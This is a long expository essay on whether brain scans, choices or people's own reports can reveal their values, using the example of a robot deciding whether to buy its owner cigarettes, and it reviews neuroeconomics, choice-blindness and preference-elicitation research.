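Marblestone suggests that addiction can be seen as a failure of the brain's internal teaching, in which its evaluative machinery gets stuck or miscalibrated. If so, the smoker's robot would have a reason to discount the craving. But calling the machinery miscalibrated requires a standard for how it should work, and evolution's goals are the wrong standard because people's goals differ from them.

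Byrnes and Marblestone mostly have a different use in mind. They hope designers could give a brain-like AI a steering subsystem that trains it to care about others, much as innate signals train people. For this purpose, reward and values can differ, as long as the reward reliably produces good values. However, a machine that cared about the smoker would still have to find out what the smoker wanted. Marblestone also accepts that Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety if language models can reach general intelligence without such an architecture, and that what steers a human brain might not steer a superintelligence.

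### Whether neuroscience makes this a technical problem

Some researchers believe that neuroscience could turn value alignment into a technical problem. They argue that the human brain is a working example of a system with human values, so scientists can study how it produces them without first settling what justice or goodness is. Artificial neural networks may also work for some of the same reasons that brains do, in which case engineers could copy what scientists find. If the parts of the brain that produce values are separable from the rest, researchers need to understand only those parts. If they are not, methods that train a machine on human feedback are probably also missing something important, which strengthens the case for studying the brain.

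One critic replied that the brain's moral reasoning fits human values only as a puddle fits its hole, because that reasoning develops alongside a person's body, friends and limited brain size. In a mind hundreds of times larger, the same reasoning might no longer fit. A supporter answered that most people would keep basic commitments, such as not killing their families, through almost any such change, and that finding out which conditions shape a person's values is still technical work. This answer is plausible for those basic commitments, but much less so for the nurse's honesty, which may depend on small details of upbringing.

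Another critic pointed out that scientists have to decide what they mean by values before they can look for them in a brain. This seems the stronger objection. Experiments could show whether a circuit for social approval responds when the nurse is alone, or whether nicotine changes the smoker's predictions of reward. They could also show that a theory of how people learn values is wrong. If two scientists agreed on all of those results but still disagreed about whether the robot should buy the cigarettes, another experiment would help only if they first agreed on what result would change their minds.

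## Brain-scan experiments that predict choices, and whether they measure welfare

Neuroscientists can predict some of a person's choices from a brain scan made before the person knew there would be a choice. The predictions are only slightly better than chance. Economists have argued for more than twenty years about whether the brain signals used for these predictions also measure how well someone's life is going.

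### What a scanner records

Most of these experiments use functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. When neurons in part of the brain fire, oxygen-rich blood flows in and slightly changes the local magnetic field. The scanner measures this change in tens of thousands of small cubes, called voxels, which are often about three millimetres wide. The measurement is indirect and slow. A picture shown for a few seconds can affect the readings for up to 24 seconds afterwards, so experimenters have to leave gaps between pictures.

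Some of this activity, called a subjective value signal, rises and falls with how much a person values what they are looking at. According to *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019), more than 200 data sets link such signals to the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. The link holds for consumer goods, lotteries, charitable donations and political preferences.

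Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to something else, the difference between what a person gets and what they expected. Computer scientists call this difference a prediction error and write it as

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the future reward the person now expects, γ discounts that future reward, and V(s) is what they expected a moment ago.

Suppose a child gets a sweet worth 10 whenever a bell rings, and ignore discounting. At first the bell means nothing to the child, so the prediction error is 0 at the bell and 10 at the sweet. Once the child has learned that the bell predicts the sweet, the error is 10 at the bell and 0 at the sweet. If the bell then rings and no sweet comes, the error is −10 when the sweet was due. Dopamine neurons behave similarly. They fire in a burst at an unexpected reward, the burst moves to the cue as the animal learns,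 and firing dips when an expected reward fails to arrive.

So a large burst shows that something was better than expected, which doesn't mean it was good. Someone who eats an excellent dinner every evening may show no burst when it arrives.

### Predicting snack choices

Economists would like to predict choices that people never get to make, such as how much they would pay to prevent an oil spill. They can ask, but people tend to overstate what they would pay. *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014) tested whether brain activity could be used to predict these choices.

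They scanned 35 people aged 19 to 36, none of whom had eaten for four hours. Each participant looked at pictures of 100 snacks, each shown three times for 2.75 seconds. Participants knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of the foods at the end, which gave them a reason to pay attention, but they did not know they would be making choices. Eight people moved their heads by more than two millimetres, which spoiled their scans, so 27 were left.

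Outside the scanner, the participants then had to pick the food they preferred from each of a series of pairs. A coin toss determined whether they would eat a food they had picked or one chosen at random.

The first ten participants chose from 200 pairs, and each food could come up several times. The predictions for these people were right well over 80% of the time, which the researchers rightly thought was too good to be true. Among about 45,000 voxels, there will usually be one that happened to respond only to pretzels. If somebody picks pretzels over crackers and crackers over raisins, a statistical model can use that voxel to identify pretzels and correctly predict pretzels over raisins. The model has then learned the preference from the choices, and the brain data only identify the food. For the other 17 participants, the researchers used 50 pairs in which every food appeared once.

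For each pair, they calculated the difference between each voxel's responses to the two foods. They fitted a model to 48 of a person's pairs, used it to predict the other two, and repeated this until they had predicted all 50. Their method penalised complicated models and kept only about 21 voxels on average.

Across the 17 people, the predictions were right 61.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 44% to 76%. The researchers also compared the success rate with the average probability that the model had assigned to its predictions. In a well-calibrated model, the two figures match.

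| What the model predicted | Correct | Expected from the model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of the 9 people for whom it beat chance | 68.2% | 72.9% |
| Choices of the other 8 people | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| Whether all 27 people, on average, liked a food more than the median food | 73% | 79% |
| The same for people whose scans the model had not used | 60.3% | 79.7% |

Smith and colleagues sorted people into the top two rows by their results, which inflates the average in the first row. Still, that row has nine people, and chance alone would have put about one there. For those nine, predictions were also right about eight percentage points more often when the predicted probability was ten points higher. For the other eight people, there was no relationship between the two.

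The model assigned equally high probabilities in both groups, so its output could not have revealed which people it was failing on. The researchers later looked for an explanation, but the model's success was unrelated to how quickly people responded to occasional test questions, how strongly their ratings of the foods varied, or how much they moved. A robot that used such a model would have to check it against its owner's actual choices before relying on it.

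The last two rows of the table concern averages, which are easier to predict because individual quirks cancel out. After choosing, all 27 participants rated each food from −3 to 3. The model predicted whether a food's average rating would be above the median more accurately than it predicted individual choices. But when the researchers fitted a model to 14 people and applied it to the other 13, repeating this with 200 random divisions, accuracy fell to about 60%. Brains seem similar enough for a model fitted to one group to work on another, but with much of its accuracy lost.

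It is also unclear how much of this activity reflected value. Accuracy fell when the researchers used only the ventral striatum and the nearby part of the prefrontal cortex. They point out that attention and arousal also tend to rise with value, so voxels that respond to them can improve predictions. This weakens the case that the model measures preferences, because a food that disgusts someone can also hold their attention. However, in a variant of the analysis that tends to keep clusters of neighbouring voxels, many of the voxels useful for prediction were in regions associated with value.

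The "preferences" in the paper's title are the choices a person would make, so if the method worked perfectly, it would predict that the smoker would choose the packet of cigarettes.

### Whether a scan adds anything to asking

The simplest alternative to predicting choices from brain scans is to ask people what they prefer. In the snack experiment, people had chosen the food they rated higher 85 to 90% of the time, so the ratings matched choices far more often than the scan-based predictions did. This comparison favors the ratings, because people gave them after choosing and may have adjusted them to fit their choices. Smith and colleagues did not test whether the scans would have predicted choices better than ratings taken beforehand.

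Other experiments had already suggested that the brain assigns value to things even when a person is judging something else about them. In 2009, Lebreton and colleagues had people judge the age of paintings, faces and houses. Activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower part of the medial prefrontal region) correlated with how highly the same people rated those items in a separate task.

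Levy and colleagues predicted choices in 2011. They first located each person's value regions with a task in which people won or lost money. Twelve people then looked 12 times at each of 20 items, including CDs, books, posters and lottery tickets. Afterwards they chose between every possible pair twice. In 56% of the choices, they picked the item that had produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. When the choice was between the items with the strongest and weakest responses, the figure was above 80%. Activity in a visual region did not predict their choices.

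These people gave the same answer to a repeated pair about nine times in ten, so their choices could have been predicted far more accurately than the scans allowed. Webb and colleagues reanalysed the data and attribute much of the shortfall to measurement error. In an ordinary regression, noise in the brain measurements makes the link between brain activity and choice look weaker than it is. Correcting for this made the estimated link almost five times as strong, though that is probably too high because the method tends to overstate the noise. The predictions barely improved, because the correction cannot restore information lost to noise.

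Webb and colleagues then compared the scans with two numbers that anyone could look up, an item's price and its star rating on Amazon:

| Information used | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Brain activity | 58–60% |
| Price and star rating | about 65% |
| All of these | 70–71% |

They fitted and scored the models on the same choices, though they report similar results when they held half the data back. The scans cost about $50,000. The scans alone predicted choices less well than public information about what strangers thought, but adding them to that information improved the predictions, probably because they contained something specific to the person in the scanner. The price and the star ratings didn't come from the participants, so the table doesn't show what the scans would add to asking participants a good question. Both data sets are more than ten years old, and better scanners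 and algorithms could raise the figures.

Scans may be more useful where people's own answers are poor. In 2011, Chua and colleagues found that smokers' brain responses to quit-smoking messages written for them predicted whether they quit. Falk and colleagues reported the same year that brain activity during health messages predicted how much people cut down on smoking. Smith and colleagues cite both studies as signs that biological measures can improve on what people report, probably because automatic processes outside people's awareness influence their choices.

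Researchers including Falk, Venkatraman and Genevsky have since used brain scans of small groups to forecast the behaviour of whole markets. A health agency could use such a forecast to pick the advertisement that will get the most smokers to quit. The forecast would be less useful to the smoker's robot, because the robot serves one person and needs evidence of whether that person is typical.

### Inferring values from surprise

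Prediction errors, like value signals, can provide information about preferences. A prediction error depends both on how much someone values a reward and on how likely they thought it was, so it also contains information about their beliefs. Bucher, Yan and colleagues set out to extend the theory of revealed preference to this signal in *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, a project they presented at a neuroeconomics meeting in 2022.

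Participants watched a wheel of fortune that offered a chance of winning $50 or $25, and otherwise nothing. The experimenters uncovered the wheel bit by bit, so people could revise their estimate of the odds. At a random moment, each participant had to name the chance of winning $50 that would be as attractive as the gamble they faced. In a pilot without scanning, 55 people gave answers that closely followed the odds. They were slightly more pessimistic while part of the wheel was still hidden, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

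The scans, which were still under way at the time, were meant to show whether activity in the ventral striatum implied the same preferences and beliefs as the answers did. This is difficult because a prediction error depends on both how much a person values the prize and how much they expected. With invented figures, an error of 6 could come from a prize worth 10 to someone who expected 4, or from a prize worth 20 to someone who expected 14. The wheel helps because the experimenters control what people have reason to expect. A robot would have to estimate separately what the smoker expects on the way to the kiosk, since nobody controls that.

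If the scans agreed with the answers, that would be good evidence for the theory of dopamine. The researchers would also have checked the brain signal against behaviour, which matters if anyone tries to use the signal to overrule behaviour.

### The case for mindless economics

In "Neuroeconomics: Why Economics Needs Brains" (2004), the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec compared the mind to a company. Economists used to treat a company as a black box that turned labour and capital into products, and they learned a great deal when they studied how owners hire and control workers. Camerer and his colleagues suggested that studying the consumer's brain might be just as useful.

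Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer disagreed in a long critique, "The Case for Mindless Economics". Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, shares many of their doubts without dismissing the field, and explains the reasoning behind them. When economists say that people maximise utility, they mean that people choose as if they did, which implies nothing about the brain. An economist doesn't need to decide between two theories of the brain that predict the same choices, and if the predictions differ, the economist can observe what people choose. For example, an economist studying how a tax affects cigarette sales needs prices and sales figures, and can treat everything that goes on in smokers' heads as noise.

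Bernheim also thinks the comparison with companies fails, because economists study exchange between people, which happens inside companies but not inside minds. He adds that a theory of the brain contains black boxes of its own, like a Russian doll, and asks whether good economics will eventually require string theory if economists must open each one.

Brain activity can easily seem to settle an economist's question, such as why people give to charity. William Harbaugh and colleagues scanned people while money went to a charity, sometimes by the participants' choice and sometimes by requirement. Activity in reward regions rose even when the transfer was required, which the researchers took as a sign of pure altruism. It rose more when people chose to give, which they took as a sign of "warm glow", the satisfaction of giving.

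Bernheim objects that economists define both motives by what people choose. A pure altruist cares how much the charity receives in total, while a warm-glow giver cares about the size of their own gift. Neither definition implies how a person feels when they have no choice. A warm-glow giver might also enjoy a compulsory gift, and an altruist might simply like being free to decide. The scans may have shown that people value having the choice, but they could not show why people give.

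The mindless view is persuasive for tax policy but less so for the smoker's robot. In situations the purchase record doesn't cover, the difference between two theories of the brain could matter before any choice exists to tell them apart. Bernheim makes a similar argument for neuroscience by comparing the brain to a computer program. Someone with the program's code can work out what it will do with a new kind of problem, while someone who has only watched it solve a few other kinds must guess. But neuroscientists have at best a small part of the brain's code, and Bernheim adds that having part of the code may be little help, since the program might use a different part when the problem changes.

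The two camps can work together on pure prediction. Camerer and Bernheim co-wrote the snack study, where they write that even a traditional economist could hardly object to using whatever data best predict choices.

### Bernheim's five obstacles to a neural measure of welfare

Some economists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries hoped to measure utility directly, and brain scanners have revived the idea. If a machine could measure a person's well-being from their brain, researchers could compare a smoker's life with and without cigarettes, and would not have to decide whether the smoker's real wish is to smoke or to quit.

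Bernheim objects to measuring welfare by brain activity alone. He imagines a malevolent power that secretly connects everyone to a machine that reproduces the brain activity of a long and delightful life, while exploiting them. Almost everybody finds this abhorrent, he argues, so there must be more to welfare than brain activity. People want to be free and to know what is really happening to them, even if that means less pleasure.

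Bernheim lists five obstacles to building a neural index of welfare. One is identifying the brain regions whose activity relates to welfare, since they aren't labeled. Another is making sure that none are missing. A scanner might easily detect the relief of a smoker's first cigarette but miss the shame of smoking in front of the children. He expects an index to give too much weight to whatever is easiest to detect, which may be physical sensation.

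Brain regions that track welfare will also have other functions, so their activity will include signals unrelated to welfare. These signals may not average out. For instance, if a region also responds to complexity, its activity could differ on a day when someone is trying to quit just because that day involves more decisions.

A measure of welfare also has to combine different feelings. If relief shows up in one part of the brain and shame in another, someone has to decide how much of one makes up for the other. The brain might compute and store a total itself, but it is hard to think of evidence that would distinguish that total from one of its components.

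The last obstacle is combining welfare across time. Suppose the smoker is better off today with a cigarette and better off in ten years without one. Even with a welfare index for each day, somebody would have to decide how much each day counts. This is harder if today's signal also changes with what will happen in ten years, because the same scan could then have two explanations. The brain may have already included future welfare in today's figure, in which case adding it again would count it twice. Or the smoker may just be feeling dread today, in which case future welfare still has to be added.

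### Why the signal cannot correct its own source

Bernheim calls finding the right brain regions the most fundamental of these obstacles, but in some ways the least troublesome, because researchers have a method for it. They look for activity that correlates with what people choose or with what they say makes them happy.

Researchers call a kind of brain activity pleasurable only because people keep choosing things that produce it, or because they report pleasure during it. In the first case, choice is the standard and the scan is a noisy substitute for it. In the second, the reports are the standard, and it's hard to see how the scan could show that a report is wrong. Some researchers point out that reports, brain activity and other bodily measurements agree with one another, and take this as confirmation that they all measure well-being. Bernheim replies that this argument is circular.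 The agreement shows that the measurements have something in common, which may or may not be well-being.

He also states the argument formally. Let E be a person's circumstances, s their brain signals, u their true well-being and h the happiness they report. Well-being may depend on signals and circumstances, so u = V(s, E). The report may depend on well-being, signals and circumstances, so h = R(u, s, E). A researcher can observe E, h and some of s, but not u, V or R. For any pattern of well-being, there are functions V and R that fit the observed reports and signals exactly.

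Suppose the smoker rates their happiness at 7 out of 10 before quitting and 5 a month later, and that activity in a reward region has dropped too. Quitting may have made them less happy. Or they may now use the scale differently because they compare themselves with the healthy people at their new gym, and the region may respond to cigarettes but have little to do with happiness. More scans of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations.

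This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result about behaviour, and the solution is again to add an assumption. For example, if we assumed that people always report higher numbers when they are better off and that nothing else affects the report, we could rank the smoker's two situations from the reports alone, without the scan. Bernheim considers that assumption untenable, along with every other he has tried.

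He would go with A if a person chose A over B no matter how or when they were asked, even if a neural index favoured B. He would assume that the index had missed something the person cared about. That seems right for someone whose choices are so consistent, but the smoker's choices are inconsistent, which was the robot's reason for using a scan.

### Wanting and liking

In addiction, the two standards that researchers use to identify a pleasure signal can conflict. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge distinguish wanting, the motivation to get something, from liking, the pleasure it gives. Berridge's experiments on rats showed that the two depend on partly separate brain systems. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food and will starve beside it, but they lick their lips as usual when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths. Robinson and Berridge argue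 that addictive drugs make the wanting system oversensitive, so people can want a drug more and more while liking it no better.

If so, a signal that researchers identified from choices would probably follow the smoker's wanting, and one they identified from reports of pleasure would follow the liking. A robot that used the first signal would buy the cigarettes, but one that used the second might not if the smoker no longer enjoyed them much. Neither signal shows whether wanting or liking matters, and both may miss the wish to quit, because a smoker can want a cigarette, enjoy it, and still think that they should stop.

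Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a different account of addiction, in which the smoker is mistaken about facts. In their account, the dopamine system learns which cues predict which rewards. With ordinary rewards, the predictions improve until the rewards are no longer surprising, and learning stops. But addictive drugs act directly on the neurons that signal surprise, so the brain registers a surprise every time someone takes the drug.

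In a made-up example, a biscuit and a cigarette are each worth 10, and after each one the brain corrects its forecast by half of the surprise. The forecast for the biscuit climbs to about 10 and stays there. If the drug keeps the surprise from a cigarette from ever falling below 2, the forecast for the cigarette keeps rising by at least 1 each time. Twenty cigarettes after it reaches 10, it is at least 30. When the smoker passes the kiosk, their brain then forecasts a reward at least three times as large as the one they will get.

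Bernheim and Rangel use this to sort choices, without measuring welfare. Economists already disregard choices based on false information. Suppose a man picks one option when he hears the alternatives described and another when he has to read part of the description. If the room was dark, or a brain scan showed damage to his visual system, we would go by the choice he made after hearing the alternatives. They argue that we should likewise disregard choices an addict makes in the presence of a cue that distorts the forecast, and go by those he makes at other times. Their example is a recovering alcoholic who drinks whenever he is with drinkers, but would gladly bind himself in advance not to drink.

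This is the most promising use of brain data in the debate, because the person makes the final decision and the robot has a clear procedure to follow. The robot would ignore purchases made in front of the kiosk and find out whether, on a calm morning, the smoker would accept a rule against buying cigarettes later. If the smoker accepts, the robot leaves cigarettes off the list. The contented smoker would reject the rule, and the robot would keep buying cigarettes.

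The method still depends on the value judgement that well-informed choices show what is good for a person. It also assumes that a high forecast is mistaken, when it could be accurate. A smoker in withdrawal really will feel much better after smoking, so a cigarette may be worth more to them during withdrawal than it was at breakfast, although many people accept that a craving exaggerates how good the next cigarette will be.

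### From signal to model to welfare

Zhu (2025), in *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?*, sets out each step in an argument from brain data to welfare. A brain measurement is a noisy reflection of some quantity in a model of how the person learns and decides, such as a prediction error or an expected value. With enough measurements, researchers can estimate the model, which describes what the person does and why. Judging what is good for the person also requires a separate function, U, that scores how well off they are. No measurement determines U, so someone has to supply it.

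Zhu illustrates this with a model of self-control in which a person's choices follow a mixture of long-run and short-run value,

λ · (long-run value) + (1 − λ) · (short-run value).

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and it may drop when the person encounters a cue. Suppose a cigarette has a long-run value of −4 and a short-run value of 6 for a smoker, and not smoking has a value of 0 for both. At home, λ is 0.7, so the cigarette's weighted value is −1 and the smoker doesn't smoke. At the kiosk, λ falls to 0.4, the weighted value rises to 2, and the smoker buys a packet.

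A scanner might detect the drop. Zhu mentions evidence that drug cues produce stronger responses in the striatum and that activity in a prefrontal region involved in control is weaker while people seek drugs. If researchers could measure λ exactly, they could explain both the abstinence at home and the purchase at the kiosk. To call the purchase a mistake, they would also have to decide that the long-run value is the smoker's welfare and the short-run value is not. Nothing in the equation favors either value. Many people would choose the long-run value, but somebody who gave up every short-run pleasure for it would have a fairly bleak life.

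Zhu proposes four conditions for using brain data to judge welfare. Researchers must show that the signal reflects the quantity they say it does, across many tasks and people. They must rule out other models that fit the same data but imply something different about welfare, or at least admit that such models exist. They must state and defend their standard of welfare. Anyone who turns the result into policy must deal with privacy, fairness and differences between people.

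The snack study suggests that the requirement about the signal is hard to meet. The method failed on eight of 17 people, for no reason anyone could find, even though they were only choosing between foods in a laboratory. The requirement about rival models is even harder to meet in addiction. A model in which the kiosk distorts the smoker's values may predict the same purchases and scans as a model in which withdrawal really changes those values. The robot should leave the cigarettes off the list if the first model is right, but may have to buy them if the second is.

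Zhu also warns designers of AI systems against maximising activity in the striatum. Cigarettes would score well on that measure, so maximising it could fail the smoker, much as maximising reward signals would fail the nurse who reported a mistake.

The choice of U matters in practice even where the evidence is strongest. Two doctors could agree that the smoker's purchases at the kiosk are cue-driven mistakes and still disagree about treatment. One might want the smoker to stop altogether, while the other might think that smoking three cigarettes a day, on a schedule the smoker sets each morning, would be better for them than repeatedly failing to quit.

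## Experiments on how well people can report their own preferences

Either doctor can simply ask the smoker what they want. Asking is the easiest way to learn about a person's inner states, and in the snack experiment people's own ratings matched their choices far more often than the brain scans did. Psychologists have nevertheless argued for almost fifty years about whether such answers come from introspection or guesswork. Broadly, people seem to be poor at reporting what caused a choice and much better at reporting what they were looking for when they made it.

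### Invented reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a set of experiments that people still cite as evidence against the reliability of introspection. In one, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the experimenters suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

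In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Word pairs like this doubled the rate of the answers they hinted at (here, Tide), from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as they would explain a stranger's, using general ideas about what usually causes it. Some direct evidence came from an experiment in which people read a grim passage from a novel, either with or without a description of a baby's filthy crib. Most people who read the description said it had made the passage more moving, and people who read the passage without it predicted the same effect. The description actually made no detectable difference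 to how moving readers found the passage.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stockings experiment, argues that sceptics have misread it. They expect people to be able to introspect the psychological causes of a decision, but introspection is about the decision process itself. Someone could introspect perfectly and still not know that the position of the stockings had influenced them. This is a fair point, and it matters for the robot. The smoker may not know that a poster outside the kiosk prompted a purchase, but still know that they wanted a cigarette.

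Later experiments cast doubt on whether people even know what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%.

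Participants who did not notice the swap explained a choice they had not made. Some of their explanations could only have been about the face they had not chosen, as when somebody who had picked a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". Giving an invented reason as if it were the real one is called confabulation.

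Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people notice changes to their stated moral views, which they might take more care over than their judgments of strangers' faces. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. They then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse two of the statements, so that someone who had agreed that governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should not. The experimenters asked people to read their answers aloud and explain them.

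Of these participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and some argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. The reversals they accepted had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points. Even when people had given the most extreme rating possible, they missed 31% of the reversals. Those who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals.

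In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that many people notice the switch and keep quiet. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which on eight trials showed them the wrong photograph as their choice. People objected to 56% of the switches. When the experimenters later explained the trick and asked which trials it had affected, people picked out more than four fifths of the switches they had not objected to, and rarely named a normal trial. Their pupils had also widened, a sign of surprise, at switches they did not mention.

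Ten people never objected at all. Nine of them said they had assumed that the wrong photographs were part of the experiment.

This does not explain away all of the earlier results. In the first experiment, people saw each photograph for five seconds, with no card trick, and they chose the one they thought had done better in a competition, which is not quite the same as the one they preferred. When Grassi and colleagues showed black-and-white faces to 23 other people, the participants' pupils again widened at switches they did not mention, but they could later identify only 29% of those switches.

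The result is only partly reassuring for a robot that relies on what people say. Of the ten people who never objected, eight admitted that they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen. These eight knew what they had picked, but said something else because the situation seemed to call for it. If the robot told the smoker "You asked me to get cigarettes yesterday" when the smoker had not, the smoker might go along with it and even explain why they had asked.

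### Overstated prices

People may also know what they want but exaggerate how much they want it. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies that each used the same method for imaginary and real payments. The median ratio of imaginary to real payments was 1.35, lower than the widely believed factor of two or three.

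One reason for the disagreement is that a few very large ratios pull up the mean. For example, if five studies found ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 2 and 10, the median would be 1.35 but the mean 3.1. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a larger analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, estimates the overstatement at about a factor of two.

If everyone overstated what they would pay by the same factor, the robot could correct for it by dividing by that factor. A smoker who said a course on quitting was worth $270 would actually pay about $200 if they overstated by the median ratio. But the ratios vary so much that the robot could not be confident which one applies to this smoker and this course.

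In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt found that asking people directly what they would pay is more accurate than indirect methods, such as inferring prices from choices between imaginary products. Marketing researchers have often assumed the opposite. The analysis covered 77 studies with a total of more than 24,000 observations. According to *Quick but not dirty*, an announcement from Schmidt's institute, IfM, the indirect methods overstated what people would pay by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. A robot may therefore estimate what something is worth to its owner more accurately by asking directly than by presenting a series of imaginary choices.

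### How well people know what they weigh

Someone choosing a flat may know that space matters more to them than the kitchen without knowing why they care about space. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate such knowledge is. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute.

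To score the reports, the researchers needed something to compare them with. In the standard model of such choices, the value of an option is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉.

Here each x is how the option scores on one attribute, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute, from −1 to 1. The researchers find the weights that best explain the person's 100 choices, then calculate the correlation between these fitted weights and the ones the person reported. A correlation of 1 means the two sets follow exactly the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated.

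An invented example with three attributes shows what the score rewards:

| Attribute | Weight fitted to choices | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Kitchen quality | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Nearby traffic | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Correlation with fitted weights | | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Report A gets a perfect score although every number in it is slightly too low, because a constant difference doesn't affect correlation. Report B mixes up the importance of size and kitchen quality, but still scores 0.57 because it correctly lists traffic as counting against a home.

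The average correlation was 0.80 in one experiment with homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 for films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. About half of those choosing homes had an easy task, because they used only one attribute and just had to name it. Excluding people who used only one attribute, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

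People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Morris and colleagues asked about three common shortcuts: deciding by a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that matters, and noting only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly reported which of these they had and had not used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Only 40% of participants weighed every attribute in full, whereas older studies of introspection had assumed that everyone does. That mistaken assumption may have made people in the older studies look less self-aware than they were.

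The results for weights surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the experiment with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three guessed 0.80, and nobody guessed higher. Senior academics were the furthest off, predicting 0.32.

Nisbett and Wilson might have replied that the participants were only inferring their weights from their own choices, as anybody could. To test this, the researchers showed each of a new group of participants all the choices one person had made, and paid them to infer that person's weights. These observers reached correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, while the original participants reached 0.80 and 0.57 without being paid for accuracy. Observers similar in age and background to the person whose choices they saw did no better than others.

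So people knew something about their choices that a motivated stranger could not see. They probably knew it through introspection, though Morris and colleagues accept that they could have used other private knowledge, such as memories of earlier choices. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which is evidence against that alternative.

The robot is in the observer's position when it reads the smoker's purchase record, which is a good reason to ask the smoker questions as well. But the experiment scored reports against the weights fitted to people's choices, so no report could have been better than those weights. The experiment therefore suggests that reports are useful when the robot has seen too few choices to fit a model, but it could not have shown that a report was right and the choices were wrong.

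Participants also gave their reports after choosing, but a robot would often need them beforehand. Carlson, Yu and Crockett found that people's descriptions of their preferences closely matched estimates from their choices, even when they gave the descriptions before choosing. This was true for choices that affected only themselves and for choices that affected others.

Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, a spread that the averages don't show. Measures of attention, reasoning ability and experience did not predict who would be accurate, and neither did questionnaires about self-insight. People who believe they know themselves well may not, so the robot cannot find out whether to trust the smoker's report by asking how well the smoker knows himself or herself.

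The task also favoured introspection in some ways. The attributes were set out in a table, and participants had little reason to be ashamed of caring about features such as the kitchen. Morris and colleagues expect people to be less accurate, or less honest, about choices that reveal social biases. The smoker's choices are probably more like those.

Reports can also suggest what kind of rule a machine should look for in someone's choices. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studied how people decide which of two patients should get a donated kidney. In earlier interviews, some people had said they cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A model that multiplies the number of dependents by a weight can't represent this, because it counts three children as three times as important as one.

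In their models, a rule can first simplify each feature, so that zero, one and three dependents might become 0, 1 and 1. A second rule then compares the two patients. The models learn both the simplifications and the weights from an individual's choices. They predicted choices as well as earlier models or better, and a person can read the rules and say whether they recognise them. Such rules could also help with the smoker. If the smoker says they never buy cigarettes when the children are in the car, the robot can check the record for that rule, which it might otherwise have missed.

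### How the question changes the answer

AI developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two examples of a system's behaviour and an algorithm infers a reward function from their answers. The algorithm has to assume something about how people's answers depend on what they want. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to answer in the way the algorithm assumes.

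The participants compared routes in a simple driving game. Players lose 1 point per move, gain 1 for a coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is ten moves away. Route A goes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for a total of −2 so far. Route B goes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3.

Most algorithms are based on the assumption that people compare these totals, called partial returns, in which case they would favour route A. People may instead compare regret, which is how far each route falls short of the best possible play. Route B can still finish with 40 points, the most anyone can get, while route A can finish with at most 35. Route B's regret is therefore 0 and route A's is 5, so someone who compares regret would favour route B.

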